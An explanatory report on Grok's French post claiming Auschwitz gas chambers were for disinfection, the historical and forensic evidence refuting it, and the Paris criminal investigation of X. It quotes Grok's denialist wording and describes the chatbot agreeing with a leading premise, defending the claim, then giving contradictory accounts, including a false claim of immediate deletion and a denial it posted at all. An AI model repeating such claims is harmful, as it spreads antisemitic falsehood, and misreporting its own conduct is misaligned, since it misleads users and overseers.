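# Grok's Holocaust-denial posts about Auschwitz and the Paris criminal investigation of X

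## What did Grok say about Auschwitz, and how did xAI respond?

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, develops and runs on X, formerly Twitter. On 17 November 2025, Grok claimed in a French-language post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were used for disinfection and not for mass murder. More than a million people, most of them Jews, died at Auschwitz-Birkenau, a Nazi death camp in occupied Poland. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the post is now part of a criminal case about X. In May, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) included denial of a crime against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok, among the offences it wants investigating judges to examine.

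When Grok posted the answer in November 2025, xAI both developed the chatbot and owned X, so it could explain the post or take it down without waiting for another company. xAI had bought X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

This exchange was public. When a user on X writes "@grok" and a question under somebody's post, Grok's own account replies in the same thread, where anyone can read and share the answer. Many people use this to settle arguments. According to Indicator, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 that tagged Grok to ask for a fact check of someone else's post. Counting other phrasings, and requests to a rival tool called Perplexity, they estimated almost 1.4 million such requests, or 7.6%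 of all interactions with the two chatbots. So when Grok gets something wrong in one of these threads, some readers will take the error for the result of a fact check.

### The exchange of 17 November

Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien give the fullest account of the thread in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, written for The Cube, the fact-checking unit of the broadcaster Euronews. They report that the thread appeared under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier and neo-Nazi militant, whom they do not name. Users there were asking Grok about common myths surrounding the Holocaust, and one asked whether Auschwitz's gas chambers were originally disinfection zones to prevent infectious disease.

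That is a leading question. The video version of the story, Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, adds that the account that asked it spreads antisemitic claims and praises Hitler, so it seems unlikely that the person was simply curious. Euronews only paraphrases the question, though, so it is hard to judge how much prompting Grok needed.

Grok agreed with the premise. It wrote that the plans of the crematoria "do indeed show facilities designed for Zyklon B disinfection against typhus", according to an English translation in The JC (2025), a Jewish newspaper in London. Zyklon B is a cyanide-based pesticide that the SS used at Auschwitz both to delouse clothing and to kill people in the gas chambers. Grok's answer acknowledged only the delousing. It described the ventilation systems as suited to disinfection "rather than mass executions",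 and the traces of cyanide in the buildings as minute, "consistent with decontamination but not with repeated homicidal gassings". It cited "controversial independent analyses" as support but named none.

Part of the French original survives in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X*, a statement that the French Human Rights League (LDH) and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme issued on 20 November 2025. The French wording closely matches the translation. Grok described the installations as "conçues pour la désinfection au Zyklon B contre le typhus" (designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus).

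Grok then went beyond the question and claimed that the accepted "narrative" survives because of "laws suppressing questioning", one-sided schooling, and a taboo that keeps people from examining the evidence closely. This is arguably the worst part of the answer, because it gives readers who look up the claims about plans, ventilation and cyanide a reason to distrust whatever they find. It also turns the French ban on Holocaust denial into a point in the deniers' favour.

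Several outlets paraphrased Grok's statements loosely, though the exact words may matter in the case. The JC says in its summary that Grok claimed the chambers disinfected bodies that were already dead, but nothing in the answer it quotes supports that. Worldcrunch puts "disinfect Jews against typhus" in quotation marks, but other reports give different wording. heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* reports that the chatbot asserted the mass murder never happened. The answer clearly implies this, but the quoted sentences discuss only the design of the buildings and the residues in them.

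Sources also differ on what exactly Grok called a "narrative". Engadget's *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok* applies the word to the gas chambers, The JC to the extermination camps, and Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien to the Holocaust as a whole. The French extract from the two rights groups stops before that passage, so it cannot show which account is correct.

Grok defended its position when at least one user challenged it over a French post. According to Worldcrunch, it replied that the US Constitution protects freedom of expression, which allows people to examine historical narratives critically without prior censorship. It added that calling any evidence-based questioning "denialism" stifles debate.

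Adamson (2025), in *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that Grok's French posts had also "listed Jewish public figures", but this allegation has much less support. The story includes no names, no wording from the posts and no indication of what the user had asked. Newsday's version of the AP story omits the phrase, perhaps because an editor trimmed it or the agency reconsidered it. Without the text of the reply, we can't tell whether Grok was promoting an antisemitic conspiracy theory or answering a banal question, so I would not rely on the allegation either way.

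### How long the post stayed up

Before it disappeared, Grok's answer had a million views, according to an AFP report carried in Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. AFP also reported that the answer, posted on Monday, was still visible at 1800 GMT (7 p.m. in Paris) on Wednesday 19 November. Counting from the end of Monday in Paris, it had been online for at least 43 hours.

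The JC and Engadget both say the post was up for three days, which would mean it came down around Thursday 20 November, though neither gives an hour. Three days is probably about right, and AFP's observation supports a minimum of 43 hours. The million views are the number of times X displayed the post, so the number of readers was presumably lower, and some of them will have found the post through others' condemnation of it.

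The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the site of the camp, was among those who objected. On 19 November it published a screenshot of the answer on X and addressed the chatbot directly, reminding it that denying the Holocaust violates X's rules. In the text that The JC reproduces, the museum cited SS documents, the testimony of survivors and witnesses, and photographs that the resistance took. It wrote that the gas chambers did have ventilation systems, to clear out the hydrogen cyanide quickly after each killing. It called denial of the gas chambers "a disgraceful assault on the memory" of the victims, among them Jews, Poles, Roma and Soviet prisoners of war. According to heise online, the museum and Grok then exchanged replies.

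Days before the Auschwitz post, Grok had made false statements about the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, and LDH and SOS Racisme accused it of lending credibility to far-right fake news about them. Ministers and rights groups soon reported the Auschwitz post to the judicial authorities.

### Grok's corrections and the company's silence

Grok posted some corrections, and its original answer disappeared from X. Neither was a statement by xAI, though the coverage can give the impression that the company apologised.

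Grok's corrections do not agree with one another. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien quote a reply in German, which they date to the day after the original answer. In it, Grok called the statement about the crematoria "false", blamed "an anomalous glitch in an early output" and "unfiltered training data", and said the output "was immediately deleted and corrected". AFP could still see the post on Wednesday evening, so it was not deleted immediately, and if the German reply dates from Tuesday, Grok claimed the deletion before it happened.

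The same two reporters found that Grok elsewhere denied ever having made the claim. The museum's screenshot, AFP's report and Grok's admissions in other threads show that this denial was false.

The JC quotes another post, which it describes as an apology. Grok called the reality of the Holocaust "indisputable", listed kinds of evidence for it and wrote "I reject denialism outright". The quoted words contain no apology and don't mention the earlier answer. AP found posts that came closer to a correction. According to Newsday's version of the AP report, Grok acknowledged in those posts that its reply had been wrong, referred to the reply's deletion, and pointed to evidence that the Nazis murdered more than a million people in the Auschwitz gas chambers with Zyklon B.

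AP also asked Grok about Auschwitz on Friday 21 November, and the answers appeared historically accurate. They do not show whether xAI had changed anything, because the story does not give the questions, and a neutral question from a journalist is a much easier test than a loaded one in a neo-Nazi's thread.

The deletion also reveals little, because the press accounts do not identify who removed the post or why. X may have decided that the answer broke its rules, as the museum had argued, or it may have wanted to limit its exposure under French law or end the embarrassment. Each would be a different admission, and X made none of them publicly. AP noted that Grok's follow-up posts came without any clarification from X.

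X and xAI did not immediately respond to AP's requests for comment, and Engadget reported that X had not answered the Guardian either. Five months later, when the French case was back in the news, Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) reported that X did not respond to multiple requests for comment. No explanation from xAI, X or Musk of Grok's November answer has come to light since, though one may exist that attracted very little notice.

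xAI had responded publicly when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. The company announced that it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posts on X, and Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That explanation might well fit the November exchange, in which a user suggested a falsehood and Grok confirmed it. But Musk was writing four months earlier about different posts, so applying his explanation to November would be a guess.

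In an earlier incident, in May 2025, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jewish dead, which was later blamed on a "programming error". The sources disagree about who gave this explanation. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien attribute it in their article to a later post from Grok, while the Euronews video attributes it to Musk, the only one of the two who can answer for xAI. Although both incidents appear in the same story, the explanation concerns the one in May and doesn't account for the Auschwitz post.

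### Why Grok cannot speak for xAI

Grok's posts are weak evidence of why it gave an earlier answer. A language model, the kind of software behind Grok, builds a reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text it has been given. That text includes the system prompt (standing instructions the developer supplies before any user writes), the user's message, and any posts or web pages the software has fetched. It normally includes no record of how the model produced an answer the day before, and often doesn't include the answer itself unless a user pastes it in or the software looks it up.

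When someone asks Grok why it denied the Holocaust, it has no logs to consult, so it can only write the kind of answer that usually follows such a question, with regret and a technical-sounding cause. "Unfiltered training data" may be part of the truth, but Grok could have produced the phrase just as easily if it were false. Its denial that it wrote the post is no more reliable, because Grok may agree with a user who insists that the post is fake, much as it agreed with the user who suggested disinfection.

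Grok could have passed on a genuine company account if xAI had written an explanation into its system prompt. This looks unlikely, because Grok blamed a glitch in one thread and denied the whole thing in another, which a chatbot working from an agreed statement should not do. Grok also claimed an immediate deletion, which a company that had checked its facts would hardly have put in a statement.

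Staff at xAI could check which version of the model wrote the answer, what its system prompt contained that day, and whether it had fetched any denialist material from X or the web before replying. They could also find out who deleted the post and when, and whether anyone changed the software afterwards. If xAI published these findings, readers would have some reason to believe them, because a company can face consequences for publishing false ones. Grok's assurance that it rejects denialism gives readers no such reason, and it leaves all of those questions open.

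## Why is the claim false, and why would a chatbot repeat it?

Auschwitz did have rooms where the SS used Zyklon B to kill the lice that spread typhus. Grok's post repeated the deniers' false claim that the gas chambers of the crematoria were for this purpose too.

The Auschwitz Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that delousing took place in rooms in the laundry, storage and hospital buildings, and in "Kanada", where the SS kept the belongings it took from deportees. These rooms were simple and suited only to treating clothes. An SS inventory of every disinfection room in the camp complex, dated 30 July 1943, does not include the gas chambers, according to Paweł Sawicki, a spokesperson for the Memorial. The first of the Birkenau crematoria had been running since March of that year, so the SS would probably have listed it if it had been a disinfection plant.

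### What the plans show

Grok's posts cited the crematoria's plans and ventilation. Ventilation alone doesn't show what the rooms were for, because the SS had to clear out hydrogen cyanide, the gas that Zyklon B releases, whether they had used it to kill people or to fumigate clothes. The better evidence is the features that make sense for killing people but not for fumigating clothes.

Several of these came up in a London libel trial in 2000. David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, had sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher because she had called him a Holocaust denier, and he lost. In his judgment, *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited* (2000), Mr Justice Gray of the England and Wales High Court stressed that he was judging how Irving had treated the evidence, and that deciding what happened under the Nazis was a task for historians. But to assess Irving's treatment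 of the evidence, he had to go through the evidence on Auschwitz in detail.

Robert Jan van Pelt, an architectural historian who testified for Lipstadt, explained how the SS redesigned Crematorium II in late 1942. The original design had a slide for sending corpses down to the basement. The new design removed the slide and let living people walk down to an undressing room and then into the gas chamber. In January 1943 a camp doctor asked for an undressing room, which a building that received only corpses would not have needed. On 31 March 1943 Karl Bischoff, the camp's head architect, urgently ordered a gas-tight door with a spy-hole. The spy-hole was to have a double pane of 8 mm glass, according to *Auschwitz-Birkenau Gas Chambers*, a page on Holocaust Denial on Trial, a website about the Irving case. Gray found it difficult to see why a room for fumigating objects or corpses would need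 a spy-hole.

Irving had argued that one of the rooms was a cellar for "fumigating objects or cadavers". According to History News Network's *David Irving*, Gray interrupted him to ask, "what is the point of gassing a corpse?" Irving replied that it would kill the lice on the body, although the ovens were in the same building.

Gray agreed with Irving that the surviving drawings and letters contain little clear evidence of chambers designed to kill, and that fumigation could explain the isolated references to gas in them. But the SS disguised what it was doing. The Memorial cites documents that label Zyklon B shipments as material for the "resettlement of Jews" or for "special treatment". Gray put great weight on the agreement between different kinds of evidence. Prisoners and camp officials gave similar accounts, and these matched the redesign of the building. He concluded that "no objective,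 fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt" that the gas chambers existed and killed hundreds of thousands of Jews.

### From Faurisson to the Leuchter report

The technical version of the denial owes much to Robert Faurisson, who taught French literature at the University of Lyon. From the 1970s he argued that the gas chambers could not have worked, partly by comparing them with those that some American states used for executions. In 1988 Ernst Zündel, a German publisher of denial literature, stood trial in Toronto for spreading false news. Faurisson and Irving helped his defence find an American witness, Fred Leuchter, who designed execution equipment. Lipstadt's book, which the judgment quotes, reports Faurisson's account that Leuchter, who had not yet been to Auschwitz, believed in the Holocaust when they first met but was convinced within two days that the gassings were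 impossible.

Jean-Claude Pressac, a French pharmacist and another of Faurisson's contacts, was drawn to denial in the late 1970s but changed his mind after working through the archives at Auschwitz. His 1989 book on how the gas chambers operated became a standard refutation of Holocaust denial.

Leuchter spent five days in Poland and chipped samples out of the ruins without permission. *A Study of the Cyanide Compounds Content In The Walls* (Markiewicz, Gubala and Labedz, 1994) summarises his results. He took 30 samples from the five buildings that had held gas chambers, and 14 of them contained cyanide, at 1.1 to 7.9 milligrams per kilogram. A single sample from a delousing building contained 1,060. Leuchter concluded that nobody could have used the five buildings to kill people, and that fumigation during an epidemic had left the traces.

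Grok's claim about minute residues "consistent with decontamination" is almost identical to Leuchter's argument. But the two contradict each other on ventilation. Leuchter wrote that the buildings had no exhaust systems, whereas Grok treated their ventilation as proof of disinfection. Leuchter was wrong about the exhaust systems. As Holocaust Denial on Trial points out, the SS blueprints of Crematoria II and III mark the air ducts in the walls, and remains of the system are still visible in the ruins.

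Leuchter's sampling was also poor. Hydrogen cyanide penetrates brick and plaster only to about a tenth of the width of a human hair. He sent the laboratory fist-sized lumps without explaining what they were for, and the staff ground them up whole, which heavily diluted any cyanide on the surface. The Toronto court refused to accept him as an expert. By the end of the London trial, even Irving agreed that the report was fundamentally flawed.

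### Why killing people leaves less cyanide

Leuchter's worst mistake was to assume that killing people takes a higher concentration of gas than killing lice, when it takes a much lower one. Lead Stories' *Science Does NOT Prove Nazi Germany's Use Of Zyklon B Gas To Commit Genocide Is Impossible* (2022) gives 100 to 300 parts per million (ppm) as enough to kill a person within 10 to 60 minutes. Holocaust Denial on Trial gives a minimum of 16,600 ppm for lice and beetles. The High Court judgment gives a smaller difference, saying that killing people takes 22 times less gas than fumigation.

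Delousing also takes longer, at about 24 hours for each batch of clothes compared with about 20 minutes for a killing, according to Markiewicz and colleagues. They take the 20-minute figure partly from the camp's commandant, Rudolf Höss. They estimate that the concentration of gas in the gas chambers hardly exceeded 1,000 ppm.

Multiplying concentration by time gives a rough measure of exposure. By this measure, one round of delousing at 16,600 ppm would expose the walls to about 1,200 times as much gas as one killing at 1,000 ppm. With the judge's ratio and a lethal level of 300 ppm, the factor is about 475. The difference in residue could be much smaller, since the SS used the gas chambers repeatedly and walls do not absorb gas in strict proportion to exposure. Still, the historical account predicts low readings in the gas chambers and high ones in the delousing rooms.

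### What the Kraków institute found

Markiewicz and his colleagues at the Institute of Forensic Research in Kraków had worried from the start that they might find no cyanide, because they estimated that at least 35 metres of rain had fallen on the ruins since the war. The first round of sampling, in 1990, seemed to confirm this worry. Only one of ten samples from the ruins contained cyanide, compared with seven of ten from a delousing block.

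For the main study they chose the spots best sheltered from rain and took pieces of only one or two grams. A separate group at the institute analysed each piece three times, using a method that could detect 3 to 4 micrograms of cyanide per kilogram. A sample counts as positive in the table if any of its three readings showed even a trace of cyanide.

| Place | Samples | Positive | Highest reading (micrograms per kg) |
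|---|---|---|---|
| Living quarters (controls) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cellars of Block 11, site of early gassings | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Crematorium I | 7 | 4 | 292 |
| Crematorium II | 7 | 6 | 640 |
| Crematorium III | 7 | 7 | 68 |
| Crematorium IV | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Crematorium V | 7 | 6 | 248 |
| Clothes-fumigation facilities | 16 | 11 | 900 |

The institute found cyanide in all five crematoria but none in the living quarters. This is hard to reconcile with Leuchter's theory of a fumigation "once, long ago". The living quarters had probably been fumigated in that way during the 1942 epidemic, and it left no cyanide that the institute could detect. The Birkenau crematoria could not have been fumigated then, because the first of them opened only on 15 March 1943.

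Some samples from the delousing facilities also tested negative for cyanide, including two of the four from the disinfection rooms in Block 3, so a single negative sample proves very little. The institute's experiments suggest that the result depends on the material and its exposure to water. After 48 hours in the same gas, a piece of wet old mortar contained 2,700 micrograms of cyanide per kilogram, while a piece of wet old brick contained none. Rinsing plaster with a litre of water removed 82.5% of the cyanide from one sample and 90.7% from another. Crematorium II, where part of the ceiling still keeps off the rain, had the highest average cyanide level of the gas chambers.

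The institute's method leaves out Prussian blue, a very durable iron-cyanide pigment that stains the walls of some delousing rooms. Deniers object to this omission. It does narrow the gap between those rooms and the gas chambers, and it means that nobody should compare these readings directly with Leuchter's. But the institute was testing whether the walls had been in contact with hydrogen cyanide at all, and Prussian blue is a bad marker for that. It forms only under certain conditions and is missing even from some rooms that everyone agrees were for delousing.

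Cyanide in a wall shows that someone used the gas there, but not what they used it for. The undressing room, the spy-hole and the witnesses' accounts show that it was used to kill people.

### What might have produced Grok's answer

xAI has not explained the November post, so every cause proposed for it is a conjecture, though some rest on documented facts.

The user asked a leading question in a thread under a convicted Holocaust denier's post. We can only guess that this led Grok to agree, but it is a good guess because xAI has described Grok doing something very similar.

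On 8 July 2025 a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best at dealing with supposed "anti-white hate", and it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then published an explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced in part. The explanation appeared under Grok's own name, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes it to the people who run the chatbot, and it contains details that only they could supply. According to the explanation, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours.

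xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked it to answer "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained. The company wrote that it had identified these lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and check whether the behaviour goes away. By xAI's account, the lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, hate speech included.

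This could easily go wrong in a thread of French neo-Nazis trading Holocaust myths. But xAI's account explains what happened in July and does not establish the cause in November. The company said after the July incident that it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system. If that is right, either another instruction had a similar effect four months later or Grok repeated the thread's claims without being told to.

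The system prompt could have contributed in other ways. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) describes another change to Grok's published instructions just before the July incident. Grok was now instructed to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. No evidence has emerged of what Grok's instructions contained on 17 November, so their role in the Auschwitz post is conjecture.

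The case that Grok repeated denial texts from its training data is stronger. If Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien paraphrase the question accurately, the user mentioned only disinfection and disease. Grok must then have taken the details about building plans, ventilation and cyanide residues from its training data, something it looked up, or other posts in the thread. Mahadevan says that xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X. In June 2025 Musk also asked users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on, and the replies included the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

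xAI said that the July fault had nothing to do with Grok's core language model, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologises For Grok's Horrific Anti-Semitic Slurs*. That may be true of what set it off. Yet an instruction to match the tone of a thread can only bring out material that the model has learned or has in front of it. Worldcrunch also suggests "hallucination", the usual term for answers that a chatbot invents. This seems a poor fit, because Grok's main arguments had been in circulation since 1988.

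### The incidents in May and just before the Auschwitz post

In mid-May 2025 Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jewish dead, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". In the same answer it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. That week it also brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. Czopek reports that on 15 May xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

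Czopek links this statement to the replies about South Africa. The supposed "programming error" behind the Holocaust answer may have been the same change. But an instruction about South Africa would not obviously make a chatbot cast doubt on the death toll, unless the change was broader than xAI described.

A few days before the Auschwitz post, Grok made false statements about the attack on the Bataclan, the Paris concert hall where gunmen killed 89 people in November 2015. Neither Worldcrunch nor LDH and SOS Racisme quote the statements. In July 2016, the fact-checking site Snopes documented a widespread rumour that France had covered up torture at the Bataclan. If Grok repeated that rumour, both incidents involved old falsehoods that appear in a lot of online text. Two such errors within days make a one-off glitch less likely, but they don't show whether the prompt, the data or the users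 were responsible.

### What tests of chatbots can show

No published test appears to score Grok on Holocaust denial in French. The closest is *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026), which put 5 to 15 scripted questions on each of nine conspiracy theories to seven chatbots, including two versions of Grok-2 Mini. Some questions were neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and others leading ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The results varied markedly with the chatbot and the theory. Safeguards seemed strongest where an answer might look racist or touch on a national trauma such as the 9/11 attacks.

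That pattern suggests Holocaust denial would be among the better-guarded topics, but it was not one of the nine theories. The researchers also collected their data between October and December 2024, and xAI had replaced those models well before November 2025. An earlier study they cite, by Kuznetsova and colleagues, did cover the Holocaust. It found that ChatGPT was surprisingly good at identifying conspiracy narratives in English but did worse in Ukrainian. That is a reason not to assume that safeguards tested in English work equally well in French, though it isn't direct evidence about Grok.

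Even a current test of this kind could easily miss a failure like the one in November. FitzGerald and colleagues started a new chat for each theory and used a fresh account for Grok, which is sensible for comparing products but removes the hostile thread that may have mattered most. Rare failures are also hard to catch with so few questions. If Grok endorsed a falsehood in one of every 10,000 replies, it would have given about 45 bad public answers to the 447,083 fact-check requests that Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted in seven months. A test of 15 questions would have roughly a 0.15% chance of catching at least one such failure. The Auschwitz post proves that Grok could deny the Holocaust in public, but we can't estimate from it how often Grok did so.

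A more informative experiment would be to rebuild the original thread and ask the same version of Grok the same French question several hundred times, switching different instructions on and off. xAI could do this, as it did in July, but outsiders would need the company's records. Paris prosecutors have said they will analyse how Grok works, according to the European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*.

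## How did the posts enter the Paris investigation, and where does it stand?

Paris prosecutors added Grok's Auschwitz post to a criminal investigation of X on 19 November 2025, two days after the post appeared. The investigation had begun ten months earlier over how X's algorithm chooses which posts people see. Investigating judges have been in charge of it since May 2026. The prosecutors have asked them to treat Musk, three companies and a former chief executive of X as suspects. No decision by the judges was publicly known by the end of August.

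### A case about X's algorithm

On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) received two reports alleging that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference. The office described the senders only as a member of parliament and a senior official at a French public institution. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, identifies the member of parliament as Eric Bothorel, of President Emmanuel Macron's Renaissance party. Bothorel complained that X was showing a narrower range of voices, that the reasons for changes to its algorithm were unclear, and that Musk was intervening personally. The official, a cybersecurity director, had noticed a surge of hateful and racist content after a major change to the algorithm.

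Prosecutors checked these claims with help from French researchers and public institutions. On 9 July 2025 they assigned the investigation to the national gendarmerie, a police force with military status. The prosecutor's office dates the case from January, though some reports date it from July.

In July, the office named two offences, both "en bande organisée" (as an organised group): tampering with the operation of an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. These sound like charges against hackers, and applying them to a company's changes to its own software is a fairly bold use of the law. According to Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity” in spreading child abuse materials*, the link was an allegation that biased algorithms had probably distorted the functioning of such a system.

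This also explains why a complaint about political bias went to cybercrime specialists. In a circular, the French Ministry of Justice (2026) notes that the Paris section can take cases from anywhere in the country if they involve attacks on data systems or computer sabotage. Holocaust denial is neither, but it came before the section because there was already an open file on X there.

X resisted the investigation from the start, months before prosecutors announced in November 2025 that they would look into how Grok works. In July it said that the French authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and for real-time data about all users' posts, and that it had refused. It also questioned the motives of the researchers who, it said, were going to examine the algorithm.

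### Who reported the Auschwitz post

The prosecutor's office told AFP on 19 November that the "Holocaust-denying comments" were now part of the cybercrime section's investigation, and that "the functioning of the AI will be analysed within this framework". Justice Info carried the statement.

Three ministers, Roland Lescure, Anne Le Hénanff and Aurore Bergé, had the post reported to the Paris prosecutor under article 40 of the code of criminal procedure, which requires any public authority, official or civil servant who learns of a crime in the course of their work to tell the prosecutor without delay and pass on the relevant information. The prosecutor then decides what to do with it, so an article 40 report has no special legal force, though one from three ministers is probably hard to ignore.

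*France moves against Musk’s Grok chatbot after Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports that the government called the content "manifestly illicit" and suggested two possible offences, denial of crimes against humanity and racially motivated defamation. The prosecutors took up only the denial, and neither list of offences they have published since includes defamation.

On 20 November, LDH and SOS Racisme announced a joint complaint for denial of a crime against humanity. Prosecutors had added the post to the case the day before, and the groups' statement described the complaint as still under way, so it can't have been the reason the post was added. Adamson reported on 21 November that the two groups had filed it. The complaint could still matter later, because French law allows some associations to join a criminal case as civil parties, with access to the file and the right to be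 heard at any trial.

The government and the two groups also turned to Pharos, the police portal for illegal online content, and to Arcom, the French media regulator. One purpose of reporting content to Pharos is to get it removed quickly. The government reported sexual images made with Grok to Pharos in January 2026 to have them removed immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content*. The Auschwitz post disappeared around the time of the November reports. Pharos may have asked X to remove it, but neither the police nor X has publicly confirmed this.

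### What Arcom and the European Commission did

Arcom helps enforce the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large platforms to act on illegal content and limit the risks their services create. It does not appear to have taken any public step over the Auschwitz post. It did publicly warn X on 15 January 2026 that the platform was liable if it failed to act on reports of non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material that Grok had generated, according to MLex's *X warned by French media regulator on Grok’s sexualized images* (2026).

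Arcom could not have done much alone, because X has its European base in Ireland and the European Commission directly supervises how the largest platforms handle the risks they create.

The Commission reacted quickly but mildly to the Auschwitz post. On 20 November a spokesperson said it had contacted X about Grok's "appalling" output, according to Newman (2025), in *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports*. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal DSA investigation of Grok on X. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, attributes that decision to the nude images of women and children that people had been making with the chatbot. The investigation concerns X's duty to assess and reduce the risks of its services. That duty is broad enough to cover Holocaust denial by a chatbot, but the Commission has shown no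 sign of pursuing the November post. The Paris investigation is the only one known to cover it.

### The search and the missed interviews

The same sexual images made the Paris case much bigger. On 2 January 2026 French ministers reported them to prosecutors, calling them "manifestly illegal", according to Reuters' *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors* (2026). Bothorel and another member of parliament, Arthur Delaporte, contacted the prosecutor's office the same day, according to *France to investigate deepfakes of women stripped naked by Grok* (Durand, Herrero and Marzolf, 2026). The prosecutors extended the investigation to cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people.

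On 3 February, gendarmes from a specialist cyber unit searched X's French offices, with the EU police agency Europol present. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed seven offences that day and nine in May, when it brought in the judges. The table groups the offences from these two lists and the office's July list, which was not exhaustive. The two child abuse image offences from February share one row.

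| Offence under investigation | July 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the operation of a data-processing system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraudulent extraction of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of a crime against humanity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Yes | Yes |
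| Running an illicit online platform | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlawful collection of personal data | No | No | Yes |
| Processing personal data without security measures | No | No | Yes |
| Breach of the secrecy of electronic correspondence | No | No | Yes |

The longer list gives prosecutors more reasons to find out how Grok works than the Auschwitz post alone would have, and any records they obtain about its safeguards could bear on both the images and the Holocaust denial. But the post is now a small part of a very large case and could easily get less attention than the child abuse images.

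The prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in Paris on 20 April, as X's de facto and legal managers at the time of the events. In this type of interview, an "audition libre", the person is not in custody and may leave. The prosecutors wanted Musk and Yaccarino to explain their position and any steps they planned to take to comply with French law. The prosecutors also summoned X employees as witnesses for the same week.

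Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came. The prosecutors "noted the absence of those summoned" (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*). They had already said that a no-show would not stop the investigation.

### The American refusal

By then the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs had told the French authorities in a two-page letter that it would not assist their investigation of X, The Wall Street Journal reported in April. According to Petrequin, the office accused France in the letter of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution the business activities of a social media platform". Musk welcomed the report and wrote on X, "This needs to stop."

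In March the Paris prosecutors alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that someone may have orchestrated the deepfake scandal to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June. The allegation has no obvious connection with the Auschwitz post. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the American authorities have acted on it.

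The refusal could matter a lot for the denial part of the case, because the xAI records that could explain the post are presumably in the United States. The gendarmes searched X's Paris offices, but the prosecutors have not published the findings. If the records weren't there, investigators will have to rely on xAI's cooperation, former employees, or testing Grok from the outside. Holocaust denial is also generally lawful in the United States, so French requests about that offence might have run into trouble under any administration.

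### What changed in May 2026

On 6 May the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation. Until then, the prosecutors had directed the gendarmes themselves. Investigating judges are now in charge (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). These judges are independent of the prosecutors and must look for evidence in the suspects' favour as well as against them. They can order searches, issue warrants and appoint experts to examine software. The prosecutors can make requests, but the judges can refuse them. When the judges finish, they decide whether to send anyone to trial.

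The prosecutors' main request so far is that the judges place X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. This would mean the judges see serious or consistent evidence against them. It would also give them rights, including access to the case file through their lawyers. English-language reports often call this step "charges", which is reasonable shorthand, but the judges can still drop the case against someone under formal investigation without a trial. The request does not name SpaceX, which bought xAI after the Auschwitz post.

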